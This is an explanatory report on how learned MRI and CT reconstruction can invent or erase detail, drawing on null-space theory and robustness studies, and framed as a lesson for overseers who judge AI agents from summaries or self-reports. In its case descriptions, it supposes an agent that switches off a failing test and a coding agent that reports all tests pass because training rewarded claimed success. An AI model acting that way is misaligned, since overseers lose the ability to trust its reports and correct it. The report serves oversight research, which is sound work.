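# Evidence shaped by a model before an overseer sees it: image reconstruction and the oversight of AI

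## Reconstruction, condensation and self-report: three ways a model shapes evidence

A fast magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan records fewer measurements than a full picture needs. An algorithm computes the picture from those measurements, and the radiologist sees only the picture. The algorithm is increasingly a neural network trained on earlier scans. It fills the gaps with patterns common in those scans, so the picture can show a feature the patient lacks or omit one the patient has.

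People who oversee AI systems often work from similarly processed material. A safety team that wants to know what an AI agent did overnight may read a language model's summary of the logs, or the agent's own final message, instead of the logs. In this report, an overseer is a person or body that judges a system or event from evidence, such as a radiologist, a court, an outside evaluator or a company's safety team. Imaging researchers have studied this kind of problem longest and in the most exact terms, so the report starts with their vocabulary.

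### From measurements to a picture

Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, compared conventional and network-assisted scans of 26 patients. With Deep Resolve, a commercial reconstruction network from Siemens, the mean time for one imaging sequence fell from 110.8 seconds to 53.7. Most users would notice only the shorter time, but the scans were faster because they collected less data. The mean acceleration factor, which is the number of measurements in a full scan divided by the number actually taken, was 3.58 with the network and 1.54 without it. The network-assisted scans also averaged fewer repeated readings. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology*, a review, reports that General Electric and Philips ship competing products. Another review, *AI in radiology and interventions*, describes deep learning as standard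 in MRI.

An MRI machine records spatial frequencies rather than the brightness of each point. These frequencies describe how strongly the body's signal varies in broad bands and in fine stripes, and the machine stores them on a grid called k-space. When the grid is full, a standard calculation (the inverse Fourier transform) turns it into an image. Filling the grid is slow, and *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018) notes that acquisition can easily exceed 30 minutes. Skipping parts of the grid, called undersampling, saves time, but the standard calculation then produces aliasing, in which copies of the anatomy fold over one another. Recovering the patient's actual anatomy then requires a further step.

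Engineers write the whole process as

y = Ax + noise

where x is the object (the true image, as a list of pixel values), y is the list of measurements, and A is the forward operator, the known process that turns one into the other. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, point out that "known" has exceptions, for instance when the patient moves. But even a perfectly known A may not be reversible. If it yields fewer independent measurements than there are pixels, many different images produce the same y.

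Suppose a machine measures only the sum of two pixels and gets 10, with no noise. The pairs (5,5), (9,1) and (1,9) all fit, as does every other pair of the form (5 + t, 5 − t). Raising the left pixel by t and lowering the right one by t changes the image but not the measurement, and the set of all such changes is the null space of the measurement operator A. In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) call these changes "invisible" to the imaging system, and they split any image into a part that the measurements fix and a part that they do not. If the true image is (1,9), the fixed part is (5,5) and the null-space part is (−4,4), which adds nothing to the sum. For real scanners, they also count changes that the machine measures so weakly that noise swamps them, which makes the practical null space larger than the strict one.

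### What fills the gap

Something other than the measurement must choose among the candidates. That something is a prior: assumptions or learned patterns that fill in what the measurements leave open. Heckel and colleagues give the usual recipe, which is to find the image x that makes

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

as small as possible. The first term enforces data consistency, the agreement between the reconstruction, passed back through the forward operator, and the actual measurements. R(x) is the prior, small for images that match the assumptions and large for others, and λ sets how much weight it gets.

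The simplest prior prefers small pixel values. Of all pairs that sum to 10, (5,5) has the smallest sum of squares, 50 against 82 for (9,1), and is called the minimum-norm answer. If this prior is given a weight of, say, λ = 0.5, the answer becomes (4,4), which no longer sums to 10. Every reconstruction method has to balance fitting the measurement against satisfying the prior.

Compressed sensing, which reached MRI in the 2000s, uses a cleverer assumption, called sparsity, that natural images become mostly zeros after a suitable change of description. One such change is a wavelet transform, which rewrites a picture as coarse averages plus finer and finer differences. The algorithm looks for an image that fits the data and has few non-zero terms in the new description. For two pixels, the wavelet description is the sum and the difference. The sum has to be 10, and the sparsest choice sets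 the difference to zero, so the answer is again (5,5). An expert wrote this rule, anyone can inspect it, and it is the same for every patient.

A learned prior comes from examples. Developers commonly take many full scans, delete part of the k-space data, and adjust a network until its output from the remaining data resembles the full image. The resulting assumptions are in the network's parameters and the choice of training scans, so there is no formula to read. A network trained on two-pixel images with a bright left pixel will return (9,1) when the measured sum is 10. If the true image is (1,9), the bright spot is on the wrong side, but the answer still fits the data perfectly because both images have the same sum.

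People might accept this because it lowers the average error. Suppose 95 patients in every 100 have the values (9,1) and the other five have (1,9). The minimum-norm answer has a squared error of 32 for every patient. The network's error is zero for the 95 patients and 128 for the other five, which averages 6.4. Its average error is therefore a fifth of the minimum-norm answer's, but its error is four times as large for the five unusual patients, who may well be the ones the scan is meant to find.

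The two kinds of error also look different. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, observe that hand-written priors tend to cause visible losses, such as over-smoothing, while networks trained on a population may insert features that are common among the training subjects but absent from the patient. A flat grey (5,5) at least looks uninformative, whereas (9,1) could be mistaken for a finding.

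Data consistency, which many networks build in, does not catch this mistake. Heckel and colleagues describe "unrolled" designs that alternate between a network step, which cleans up the image, and a correction step, which pulls it back towards the measurements. Suppose the network step produces (9,3). The sum is 12, two more than the measured 10, so an exact correction takes one from each pixel, giving (8,2). Now suppose it produces (9,1). The sum is already 10, so the correction does nothing. It can only move both pixels up or down together, so it cannot turn (9,1) into (1,9). Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, describe the same problem in diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps. In their analysis, false content enters at the prior's proposal, before the measurement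 correction acts.

### Names for the errors, and a score that misses them

Hallucination usually means realistic but false detail in an output, including the false absence of a real feature. Çukur and colleagues call false additions leakage and false absences loss. The network's (9,1) has both, since it adds a false bright spot and omits a real one. Definitions differ on borderline cases. Jin and colleagues require content that looks meaningful, so blur alone need not count, and (5,5) would be a poor image but not necessarily a hallucinated one. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, think the boundary depends on the application, since a feature too unreliable to measure from may still be useful for a diagnosis.

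*HalluGen* (2025) makes a distinction that is more useful to an overseer, between false details that contradict the measurements and false details that fit them. The overseer can expose (9,3), which contradicts the measurements, by checking it against the data. Exposing (9,1), which fits them, requires the true image or outside knowledge of what the object should look like.

The worry extends to clinical images. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, from the same Siemens product family, which rated 94.5% of the accelerated sequences good or fair but found newly introduced artefacts in 84.8% of them. Artefacts include more than hallucinations, so 84.8% is not a hallucination rate. But some of the new artefacts were in the temporal lobes and could have been mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations confirmed that there was no lesion.

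Instability is a separate fault, in which a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output. If the measured sum rises from 10.00 to 10.01, the minimum-norm answer moves only from (5,5) to (5.005,5.005), but an unstable network might jump from (9,1) to roughly (1,9). Bhadra and colleagues express stability as a bound, under which the distance between two outputs is at most a constant α times the distance between the two inputs. For the minimum-norm rule α is about 0.7, while for the jumping network it would have to exceed 1,100. However, Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method can be so stable that it must get some small details wrong.

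Developers commonly grade reconstructions with the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced as a measure of lost structure, in place of a simple count of pixel errors. For a patch a of one image and the matching patch b of a reference,

SSIM = [2·mean(a)·mean(b) + c₁] · [2·cov(a,b) + c₂] ÷ ([mean(a)² + mean(b)² + c₁] · [var(a) + var(b) + c₂])

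where var is the variance within a patch, cov is the covariance between the two, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. Comparing (9,1) with the true (1,9), the means agree but the covariance is −16 against variances of 16, and the score is close to −1, about as bad as it gets.

In a real image, the software averages the score over many patches. If 999 of them are perfect and one is reversed like this, the average is 0.998. A lesion can be smaller than one patch. Iagaru and colleagues note that hallucinations are often small details that SSIM and similar scores do not detect, and Çukur and colleagues advise caution in treating such scores as evidence of diagnostic value. SSIM also needs a reference image. Researchers can get one by taking a full scan and discarding part of the data to simulate a fast scan, but a hospital that runs only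 a fast scan has no full scan to compare it with.

### What later processing cannot restore

Behind the two-pixel example stands a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. In words: no later step can restore information about an event that an earlier step dropped. Write x for the object, y for the measurements and x̂ for the finished picture, and suppose the picture depends on the object only through the measurements, so that the three form a chain x → y → x̂. Then

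I(x; y) ≥ I(x; x̂)

where I, the mutual information, is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The picture can tell its reader at most as much about the object as the measurements could.

In the earlier population of 95 and five, the sum is 10 for every patient, so measuring it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about which side is bright. Neither does any picture computed from the sum, however sharp. The network's answer is right 95% of the time, but the same guess would have been right just as often before the scan. Anything that a later step seems to restore therefore comes from a prior, which describes patients in general, or from a new source, such as a second measurement of the left pixel alone. If that pixel measures 1, the answer is (1,9) and no prior is necessary.

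Taken alone, the inequality would seem to rule out any benefit from processing data. *A signal detection model for quantifying over-regularization in non-linear image reconstruction* (2020) applies this reasoning to an "ideal observer", a theoretical reader who makes the best possible use of whatever data it gets and so has no reason to reconstruct an image. In a test where the observer had to pick which of two data sets contained a signal, the ideal observer scored 86.57% on the raw data, and no reader of the reconstructed images, human or machine, could score higher.

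*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that processing data can never lower the error rate of the best possible classifier for a two-class problem. It also shows that a classifier that must learn from a finite number of examples can benefit from processing. A suitable simplification, which keeps the difference between the classes and discards irrelevant variation, improves its accuracy at any finite sample size. The simplification adds no information but makes the existing information easier to use. Some processing is worthwhile for human readers too, because radiologists cannot diagnose from k-space and a safety team cannot read a million lines of logs overnight. It is still an open question how much an overseer loses through this processing and whether the loss can be detected afterwards.

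### Three cases

That depends heavily on what exists besides the processed version. This reference uses its own division into three cases, based on the original record, meaning the earliest stored data about an event, before any model has processed it. Other writers may use the same words differently.

In reconstruction, a model computes a full image or account from measurements that do not determine it, and no full original ever existed. Fast MRI is the standard example. If the k-space data is stored, a later analyst can test the image against it or run a different algorithm, but no record exists of the unmeasured part of k-space. Often even the partial record is not kept. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) says that raw scanner data "is not often recorded or publicly shared", and the raw data for the 20,000 clinical examinations that Zbontar and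 colleagues released as finished images was lost during acquisition.

An AI company would face the same situation if it saved storage by logging only every tenth tool call an agent made (a tool call is a request to run a program, fetch a page or send a message). After an incident, the safety team might ask a language model to write out what happened between the logged calls. The account may read smoothly and agree with every logged call, but it would tend to fill the gaps with what usually happens in such runs, even though the team is asking because this run may have been unusual.

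Condensation shortens a record that still exists in full. Suppose the company has kept the whole transcript (the stored sequence of the agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning text and tool calls), and a model condenses 900 pages of it into one. The summary omits the line on page 412 where the agent switched off a failing test. Because of the data processing inequality, nobody can recover that line from the summary alone. The overseer can still find it in the transcript, but needs time and some reason to suspect that page 412 is worth reading.

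A self-report is an account of events written by the system whose conduct is being checked. For example, a coding agent finishes a job and writes that all tests pass, and an evaluator grades the job from that message. The problem is that the agent is reporting on its own work. An archived complete transcript offers a way to check the report, but does not remove this problem. Unlike an MRI network's errors, the agent's errors might depend on whether the facts reflect badly on it, for example if its training rewarded reports of success more reliably than success itself.

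The cases can overlap. An agent's summary of its own transcript is both a condensation and a self-report, and an evaluator can still check it against the transcript. If an agent reconstructs the missing nine-tenths of its own log, the evaluator has no full record to check it against, and the reconstruction was written by the agent being evaluated.

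## The view that invented and erased detail is built into the problem

The network in the two-pixel example put the bright spot on the wrong side because a single sum does not determine two numbers. A group of mathematicians including Vegard Antun, Anders Hansen, Ben Adcock, Nina Gottschling and Matthew Colbrook argues that reconstruction methods for real scanners face much the same problem. They say a method that recovers more detail than the measurements support is liable to invent detail, erase it, or produce a very different image after tiny changes in its input. Avoiding this requires accepting a less detailed image or using reliable knowledge about the object from another source.

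### The 2020 stability test

The group's best-known evidence is an experiment in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020), which tested six networks. Four reconstructed MRI scans, and two reconstructed computed tomography (CT) scans, which combine X-ray measurements from many angles. The networks came from papers of 2017 and 2018, so the results describe an early generation of the technology.

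The group expected the networks to fail. Hansen told the University of Cambridge that a short scan limits image quality, and that networks in some sense break this limit and become unstable as a result.

To test the idea, the team searched for the most damaging small change to each input. For an image x, a forward operator A and a network f, their algorithm looked for a change r that makes

‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖

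large while ‖r‖ stays small. The double bars stand for overall size, such as the square root of the sum of the squared values. The algorithm adjusted r over and over to increase the damage, and stopping it early gave weaker disturbances.

The team made three disturbances of increasing size for Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, all almost invisible when added to the image. The largest distorted the output so badly that a clinician would have discarded it. The smallest is more worrying because it produced a wrong image that still looked like plausible anatomy. The same artefact remained when the team added random noise a quarter as large as that disturbance, so the failure did not depend on one exact pattern.

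AUTOMAP is a neural network that reconstructs brain scans, and its inventors had advertised it as immune to noise. The team testing it drew a small heart on a brain image to stand in for a detail that matters, then added four disturbances of increasing strength to the measurements. As the disturbance grew, the heart faded from AUTOMAP's output and finally vanished. The output then looked like an ordinary noisy MRI scan, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that an object was missing.

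As a control, the team ran the same disturbed data through sparse regularization, the family of hand-written methods that includes compressed sensing. The disturbances that damaged Deep MRI had no effect on it. If the control had failed too, the fault might have lain in the measurements. But the comparison favours sparse regularization, because the team tuned each disturbance to a network and never designed one against the control.

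The team also drew card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" on scans to test whether the networks would reproduce them, and checked whether extra measurements improved the image. A dash in the table marks a combination that the main article does not illustrate.

| Network | Training images | Data kept | Tiny worst-case change | Small added detail | More data than in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
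| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | 60% | Severe damage | Kept | Cannot accept it |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | 20% | — | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | 33% | Severe damage | Kept | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | 15% | Severe damage | Partly degraded | No improvement |
| Ell 50 | Drawn ellipses (CT) | 50 angles | — | Lost entirely | Much worse image |
| Med 50 | Patient CT scans | 50 angles | Clear artefacts, but less unstable | — | Worse image |

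Ell 50 was trained only on ellipses, so its inability to draw letters is little evidence about networks trained on patient scans. The last column is more surprising, because more measurements should improve the picture, as they do with older methods. The networks had learned to work with one pattern of missing data, and a fuller scan no longer matched it. This is a practical problem, because Philips scanners let the operator change the amount of undersampling for every scan. Antun and colleagues estimate that a hospital might need hundreds of separately trained networks to cover all the settings.

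Deep MRI and AUTOMAP reproduced symbols that were absent from their training images, but tiny disturbances severely damaged their reconstructions. Across the six networks, the team noticed that those very stable in one of these respects tended to be very unstable in the other. Six networks are too few to establish a rule, but the theory that followed gives a reason to expect one.

### Why two good reconstructions force a large jump

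*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; final version in *SIAM Review*, 2025) gives a general argument that applies to any continuous reconstruction method, whether a person wrote it or a network learned it. "Kernel" is another word for the null space.

Take two images, x and x′, which might be a healthy brain and the same brain with a lesion. Let Ψ be the method, so that Ψ(Ax) is its output from the measurements of x. Suppose that, for some small number η,

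- Ψ recovers x with an error below η,
- Ψ recovers x′ with an error below η, and
- the measurements Ax and Ax′ differ by at most η.

Now imagine walking from x to its reconstruction, from there to the reconstruction of x′, and from there to x′ itself. The direct distance cannot be longer than this detour:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − Ψ(Ax)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖

The opening and closing legs are each shorter than η. The middle leg, which is the gap between the two outputs, must therefore be longer than ‖x − x′‖ − 2η. Yet the two inputs differ by at most η. Dividing the gap between the outputs by the gap between the inputs gives

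L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

where L is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the method magnifies a small change in the measurements near Ax. It plays the same role as the constant α in the earlier definition of stability.

If the two images are a distance of 1 apart and η is 0.01, then L is at least (1 − 0.02)/0.01 = 98. A change of at most 0.01 in the measurements moves the output by more than 0.98, almost the whole distance from the healthy brain to the diseased one. If η is 0.001, L is at least 998.

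The two-pixel machine needs a small change to show this effect, because no method can return two different answers to one reading. Suppose the machine also records a thousandth of the difference between the pixels, left minus right. It then reads 10 and 0.008 for (9,1), and 10 and −0.008 for (1,9). A method can recover both images by multiplying the second reading by 1,000, but this turns a change of 0.016 in the readings into a change of 11.3 in the image, a factor of about 700. If the machine's noise is around 0.02, noise alone can determine which pixel looks brighter.

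The same reasoning explains both kinds of medical error. The difference e = Ax′ − Ax is no larger than η. If a disturbance adds e to the healthy patient's measurements, the scanner records exactly what it would have recorded from the patient with the lesion. The method then draws a lesion, which is a false positive. If a disturbance adds −e to the measurements of the patient with the lesion, the method erases the lesion, which is a false negative. Since the method is continuous, disturbances close to e have nearly the same effect.

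### Hallucination without instability

A method can hallucinate even when it is stable. Suppose that a lesion changes the measurements by at most a very small amount δ, because it lies in or near the null space. Suppose also that a method magnifies changes by a factor of at most L and reproduces the brain with the lesion to within δ. Gottschling and colleagues prove that the method will then add the lesion to its image of the healthy brain, and that this image will be within (1 + 2L)δ of the diseased one. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.03. The measurements are too similar for the method to distinguish the two patients, so it cannot reconstruct both correctly.

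They demonstrated the effect with a network trained on 1,200 ordinary brain images and one that had been altered. The altered image contained a drawing of Mickey Mouse, designed to lie in the null space, and a drawing of a thumb, which showed up clearly in the measurements. Training therefore rewarded the network for producing a figure that could not be detected in the measurements. When the team used the network to reconstruct the same brain image with both drawings removed, Mickey Mouse appeared and the thumb did not.

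The researchers planted that failure, so it shows how such a failure happens, but not how often. It could also happen by accident. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, and a fourfold accelerated scan takes only 16,384 measurements. That leaves 49,152 independent ways for the image to change without affecting the measurements. Any training set of real scans may include lesions that consist largely of such changes.

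Gottschling and colleagues point out that two common safeguards, enforcing data consistency and training on several sampling patterns, do not remove the mechanism. Good scores on test images do not rule out hallucinations either. Given any method that is accurate on a finite set of images, and a sizeable detail that the scanner barely registers, they can construct infinitely many larger sets in which the method hallucinates on every added image. The original set can include all the training and test scans, so this problem differs from overfitting, in which a network does well on its training data and badly on the test data.

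The theorem also shows that someone who knows the larger set can compute networks that avoid these errors, provided the network may vary with the input. For patients, this would require a description of what human brains can look like, including diseased ones. The troublesome sets in the proof are mathematical constructions, and the proof does not establish that real brains form such a set.

### The accuracy-stability trade-off

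Turned around, the inequality gives the price of stability. If the measurements of two images differ by d, and a method magnifies changes by at most L, then its two outputs differ by at most L × d. It must therefore miss at least one of the images by

(‖x − x′‖ − L × d) / 2

or more. For images a distance of 1 apart whose measurements are 0.01 apart, a method with L = 1 misses one of them by at least 0.495, about half the distance between them. The best it can do for both patients is a compromise, such as a lesion at half strength. Raising L to 98 brings the unavoidable error down to 0.01, but the method then reacts to disturbances of 0.01 as if they were disease. If the scanner's noise is about that size, the data do not really distinguish the two patients, and the additional accuracy on clean data comes at the cost of reliability on noisy data.

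Gottschling and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with three networks of the same design, adapting an experiment by another group. They trained all three on the same 25,000 images of ellipses, with about 17% of the measurements, but the measurements were clean for one network, slightly noisy for another and very noisy for the third. The team then reconstructed an image with the letters "SIAM" on it, although the training images contained no text. The networks trained on clean and slightly noisy data reproduced the letters accurately, but the one trained on very noisy data did not. Under worst-case disturbances, averaged over ten images, the network trained on clean data was the least stable and the one trained on very noisy data was the most stable.

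Adding noise during training is thus a simple way to improve stability. Choosing how much to add is harder, and Gottschling and colleagues regard the best balance as an open problem.

Sparse regularization, an apparent exception, withstood the disturbances in the 2020 test because its guarantees cover a restricted class of images, those with few significant terms in a description such as wavelets. The guarantees also require a scanner whose measurements distinguish between clearly different images in that class. When both conditions hold, the class contains no troublesome pair x and x′. The method can still fail on an image outside the class, but it then tends to leave wavelet artefacts that do not resemble anatomy, and it would be very unlikely to draw Mickey Mouse.

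This advantage has limits. Gottschling and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found sparse methods vulnerable to worst-case noise too, though arguably less so, and that the findings conflict. They present the trade-off as a constraint on every method. Networks are more exposed to it because training minimizes their error on the examples they learn from, even when the measurements can't support that accuracy.

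### How often the failures occur

Critics have called tests that search for the worst disturbance unrealistic, because the search may find one that no scanner would ever produce. The group replies that ordinary random noise can cause the same errors. Harmful disturbances fill a small region around e rather than a single point, and Gottschling and colleagues prove that noise able to take any value has a nonzero chance of landing in that region. They also prove that this chance can be as close to certainty as one likes for some normally distributed noise whose average is no larger than η.

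The near-certainty is less alarming than it sounds because the proof uses noise that clusters tightly around e, the harmful disturbance itself, whereas textbook scanner noise averages zero. For zero-average noise, the theorem guarantees only a probability above zero, which could be one in ten or one in a trillion. Gottschling and colleagues state that the result does not specify how widely the noise must spread. A companion theorem covers very weak noise when the number of measurements is large, but its high probability also requires the noise to have an average close to a harmful disturbance.

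Their experiments with random noise are also mixed. In one example, noise with an average of zero made a version of Deep MRI remove an important feature from a heart image. In another, noise centred on worst-case disturbances that the team had computed for a different image made AUTOMAP produce severe artefacts, which looked unnatural enough for a practitioner to notice. The first example is more realistic, but one example cannot establish how often such noise removes important features.

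In a hospital, the disturbance would be a mixture of noise, patient movement, anatomical variation and equipment faults. Antun and colleagues accept that estimating the probability of a harmful mixture may be very difficult. They also write that large statistical tests might show that the resulting artefacts are infrequent, and that instability alone should not rule out using networks.

The theorems cannot settle this, because they show only that a method must be unstable if it recovers two clearly different images from nearly identical measurements. A fast scan has a large null space, so such pairs are easy to construct mathematically. But the clinical error rate depends on how many pairs represent two plausible patients who differ in something a doctor would treat, and on how common each kind of patient is. Distance in pixel values does not measure whether a difference matters medically.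 Estimating the error rate therefore requires facts about anatomy, disease and scanners that the theorems do not provide, although Iagaru and colleagues have since studied conditions for hallucination that are relevant to particular reconstructions.

### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

If perfect recovery is impossible, ordinary training does not necessarily produce the best available compromise. In the original two-pixel problem, (5,5) has the smallest worst-case error, but a network trained only on (9,1) will output (9,1). Gottschling and colleagues prove more generally that, for some sets of images, any suitably steady method that achieves a small error on the training examples cannot be the best method for the whole set.

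Another obstacle is that a stable and accurate network may exist but be impossible to train. Universal approximation theorems guarantee that large enough networks can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired, so if a stable and accurate method exists, so does a network that behaves like it. In *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) summarize their proof that in some cases no algorithm can train such a network.

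The proof appeared the same year in the journal that had published the stability test. Its preprint, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, shows that the barrier arises in well-conditioned problems, where small errors in the data need not cause large errors in the answer. The barrier is therefore separate from the magnification of noise, and letting the algorithm make random choices does not remove it.

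Part of the trouble is that computers work with approximations. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), which discusses the result, notes that a real algorithm receives the forward operator and the measurements only to limited precision. A toy problem shows how this can defeat every algorithm. Find two numbers a and b that satisfy

a + c × b = 1

and make |a| + |b| as small as possible, which is the kind of rule that sparse methods use. If c is slightly below 1, the answer is (1,0). If c is slightly above 1, the answer is very close to (0,1). If c is exactly 1, both are correct, as is any mixture of the two.

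Suppose that an algorithm can read c to any number of decimal places, and keeps getting 1.000… It must eventually stop and answer, because c may be exactly 1. But the true c could still be slightly above or below 1, and any answer will be far from correct for at least one of those two cases. Reading more digits only postpones the problem. Tossing a coin between (1,0) and (0,1) is right half the time. No procedure finds a correct answer for every c, even though one always exists.

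Colbrook, Antun and Hansen prove barriers of this kind for training networks, and they can set the barrier at a chosen level of accuracy. An accurate network can exist even when no algorithm can compute it, a point Colbrook makes in the title of a talk in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, "Why Existence Does Not Imply Computability". In some problems, for example, no algorithm can compute a network correct to three digits with a probability above one half. An algorithm can reach two digits in the same problems, but only with an unlimited supply of training data, and can reach one digit with a small, fixed amount.

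The proof concerns specially constructed problems and does not show that MRI reconstruction is one of them. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* reports that the same work also shows that an algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network under certain conditions, and that the mathematicians built an example called FIRENET. One condition is sparsity in levels, which means that the image has few significant wavelet terms at each scale, from coarse outlines to fine detail. FIRENET's guarantee therefore depends on an explicit assumption about the images, as the guarantees of sparse regularization do.

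## The view that learned reconstruction can be made as dependable as older methods

Engineers and radiologists who defend learned reconstruction mostly accept the mathematics of the null space, but reply that it applies to every method that makes a picture from too few measurements, including methods that hospitals have trusted for years. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* gives the history. Critics of early CT pointed out that a limited number of X-ray views allows "ghost" structures, which agree with the data but don't exist. Critics of later iterative methods complained that users could see what they wanted to see. Compressed sensing with badly chosen settings can create tumour-like features or erase diseased vessels. Engineers worked on each problem, and commercial scanners now run several of these methods. On this view, learned reconstruction is going through the same process,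 and a fair test would compare it with the older methods under the same conditions.

### Attacking the older method too

The 2020 stability test used disturbances designed only against networks, so it did not make that comparison. Genzel, Macdonald and März, in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020; journal version 2022), also designed disturbances against total-variation (TV) minimization, a hand-written method. They compared it with more than 25 networks, which took over two years of computing time on graphics processors to train. Among the images that fit the measurements, TV minimization picks the one with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels, so it favours flat regions with few edges. Mathematicians have proved limits on its error for images of that kind.

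The team had a reason to doubt that reconstruction networks must be fragile. An image classifier has to switch from one label to another somewhere, so a tiny change to an input near that boundary can change its answer completely. A reconstruction network outputs a whole image, which can change gradually.

For each true image x, the attack searched for a disturbance e of the measurements that made

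‖Ψ(Ax + e) − x‖

as large as possible, with the size of e capped. Here Ψ is either a network or TV. The search needs to know how each measurement affects the output, and that is hard to work out for TV, which reaches its answer through many rounds of optimization. The team wrote those rounds out as one long calculation that standard software could trace.

The table gives the average error as a percentage of the size of the true image. U-Net is a network that cleans up a rough first reconstruction. ItNet alternates this cleanup with corrections that bring the image closer to matching the measurements.

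| Test images | Worst-case noise | TV | U-Net | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat one-dimensional signals | None | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| | 6% | 17.2 | 18.3 | 16.4 |
| Handwritten digits | None | 15.3 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| | 10% | 50.9 | 25.1 | 18.1 |
| Drawn ellipses | None | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| | 8% | 20.7 | 20.4 | 19.0 |
| Knee MRI | None | 8.4 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| | 2.5% | 13.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

The flat signals suit TV perfectly, but under the strongest attack it did only about as well as the networks. On the knee scans, where the methods had about 17% of the measurements, TV lost more accuracy than either network. Random noise harmed every method far less than worst-case noise did. At 8% random noise on the ellipses, for example, TV's error was 5.5% and ItNet's was 2.5%.

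Under the strongest attack on the ellipse images, the networks' reconstructions contained ellipses that were not there. When Genzel and colleagues ran TV on the measurements that had caused ItNet's errors, the same false ellipses appeared. They concluded that the attack had in effect written ellipses into the data, and that any method would have reconstructed them. The networks therefore showed no special instability, but their errors may be harder for a reader to spot. Disturbances designed against TV produced blur, false steps and stray dots, while the networks' images stayed sharp and their errors resembled the training images. In the knee images, tiny vessel-like structures appeared in the outer fat.

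Nobody can prove that a search for the worst disturbance has found it, so a method may look robust because the search failed. The reported errors are also averages over whole images, and Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that such measures can miss small distortions that matter medically.

They also fed the reconstructions to a digit classifier. Small disturbances made the classifier misread a 9 that was still plainly a 9 in the picture, whether TV or a network had reconstructed it. A hospital that adds an automated reader would therefore add another source of instability, even if the reconstruction were sound.

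### Unfamiliar scans and small features

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, tested more kinds of failure on 4x accelerated MRI. They compared two trained networks, U-net and the more accurate VarNet, with a wavelet-based sparse method and an untrained network called ConvDecoder. An untrained network is fitted to each scan separately, without data from other patients, so its structure alone acts as the prior.

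Darestani and colleagues attacked each method on ten knee images, with disturbances of up to 8% of the size of the measurements, and then tried every disturbance on all four methods. All four were vulnerable. Disturbances built against U-net had little effect on the sparse method, and vice versa. The sparse control in the 2020 test may therefore have survived only because no disturbance had been built against it, and Gottschling and colleagues have since acknowledged that sparse methods are vulnerable too. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the four methods by robustness because their search for disturbances may have worked better on some methods than on others.

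They then ran three tests with different images. In the first, they used methods tuned on one collection of knee scans to reconstruct 18 knees from another, with slices 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm. In the second, they used methods tuned on knees to reconstruct brains, and methods tuned on brains to reconstruct knees, with 100 images of each. The third used the 100 images, out of 995, on which a separate network had scored worst. In each test, SSIM scores fell by similar amounts for trained and untrained methods, and the method that was most accurate on familiar scans usually remained the most accurate.

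This is perhaps the most surprising result in the paper, because the sparse method takes little from other patients' data beyond a few settings. But the team adjusted the resolution of the new knee data by hand before giving it to VarNet, which otherwise performed badly on it. Networks trained on knees also left visible folded copies of anatomy in some brain images, so methods whose average scores drop by similar amounts may still make different mistakes.

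To test small features, the team measured the error inside areas that annotators had marked as real abnormalities in 22 knee images. VarNet did best, followed by U-net, ConvDecoder and the sparse method, the same order as for overall image quality. This counts against the idea that networks achieve good overall quality by sacrificing small details. But 22 images provide little evidence about rare abnormalities, and a low pixel error does not guarantee that a radiologist would recognise a tear.

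### Four ways to make a network steadier

**Data-consistency layers** are the correction steps that turned (9,3) into (8,2) in the two-pixel example. In ItNet, each correction is

new x = x − λ · A*(Ax − y)

where A* carries a mismatch in the measurements back to the pixels that produced it, and λ is a step size that the network learns. ItNet had the lowest error of the three methods in all four of Genzel and colleagues' tests at the highest noise level. The correction still cannot touch a mistake that lies in the null space.

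**Noise injection**, or jittering, adds fresh random noise to the measurements each time the network trains on an example. It addresses a flaw in the usual training data, which developers make by deleting data from a full scan. The remaining measurements match the target image exactly, noise included, so the network learns to rely on them too much. Researchers call this an "inverse crime". When Genzel and colleagues trained ItNet without jittering, its error on the digits rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise.

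The two-pixel machine that also records a thousandth of the difference shows why this works. With clean data, the best multiplier for that second reading is 1,000. If half the patients are (9,1) and half are (1,9), and training adds noise with a typical size of 0.02, the multiplier with the smallest average squared error is only about 138. The lower multiplier makes the method seven times less sensitive to disturbances, but it does so by giving up detail that the noise would have obscured. Even with a clean reading from the patient (9,1), the method returns roughly (5.6, 4.4), which is nearly flat grey.

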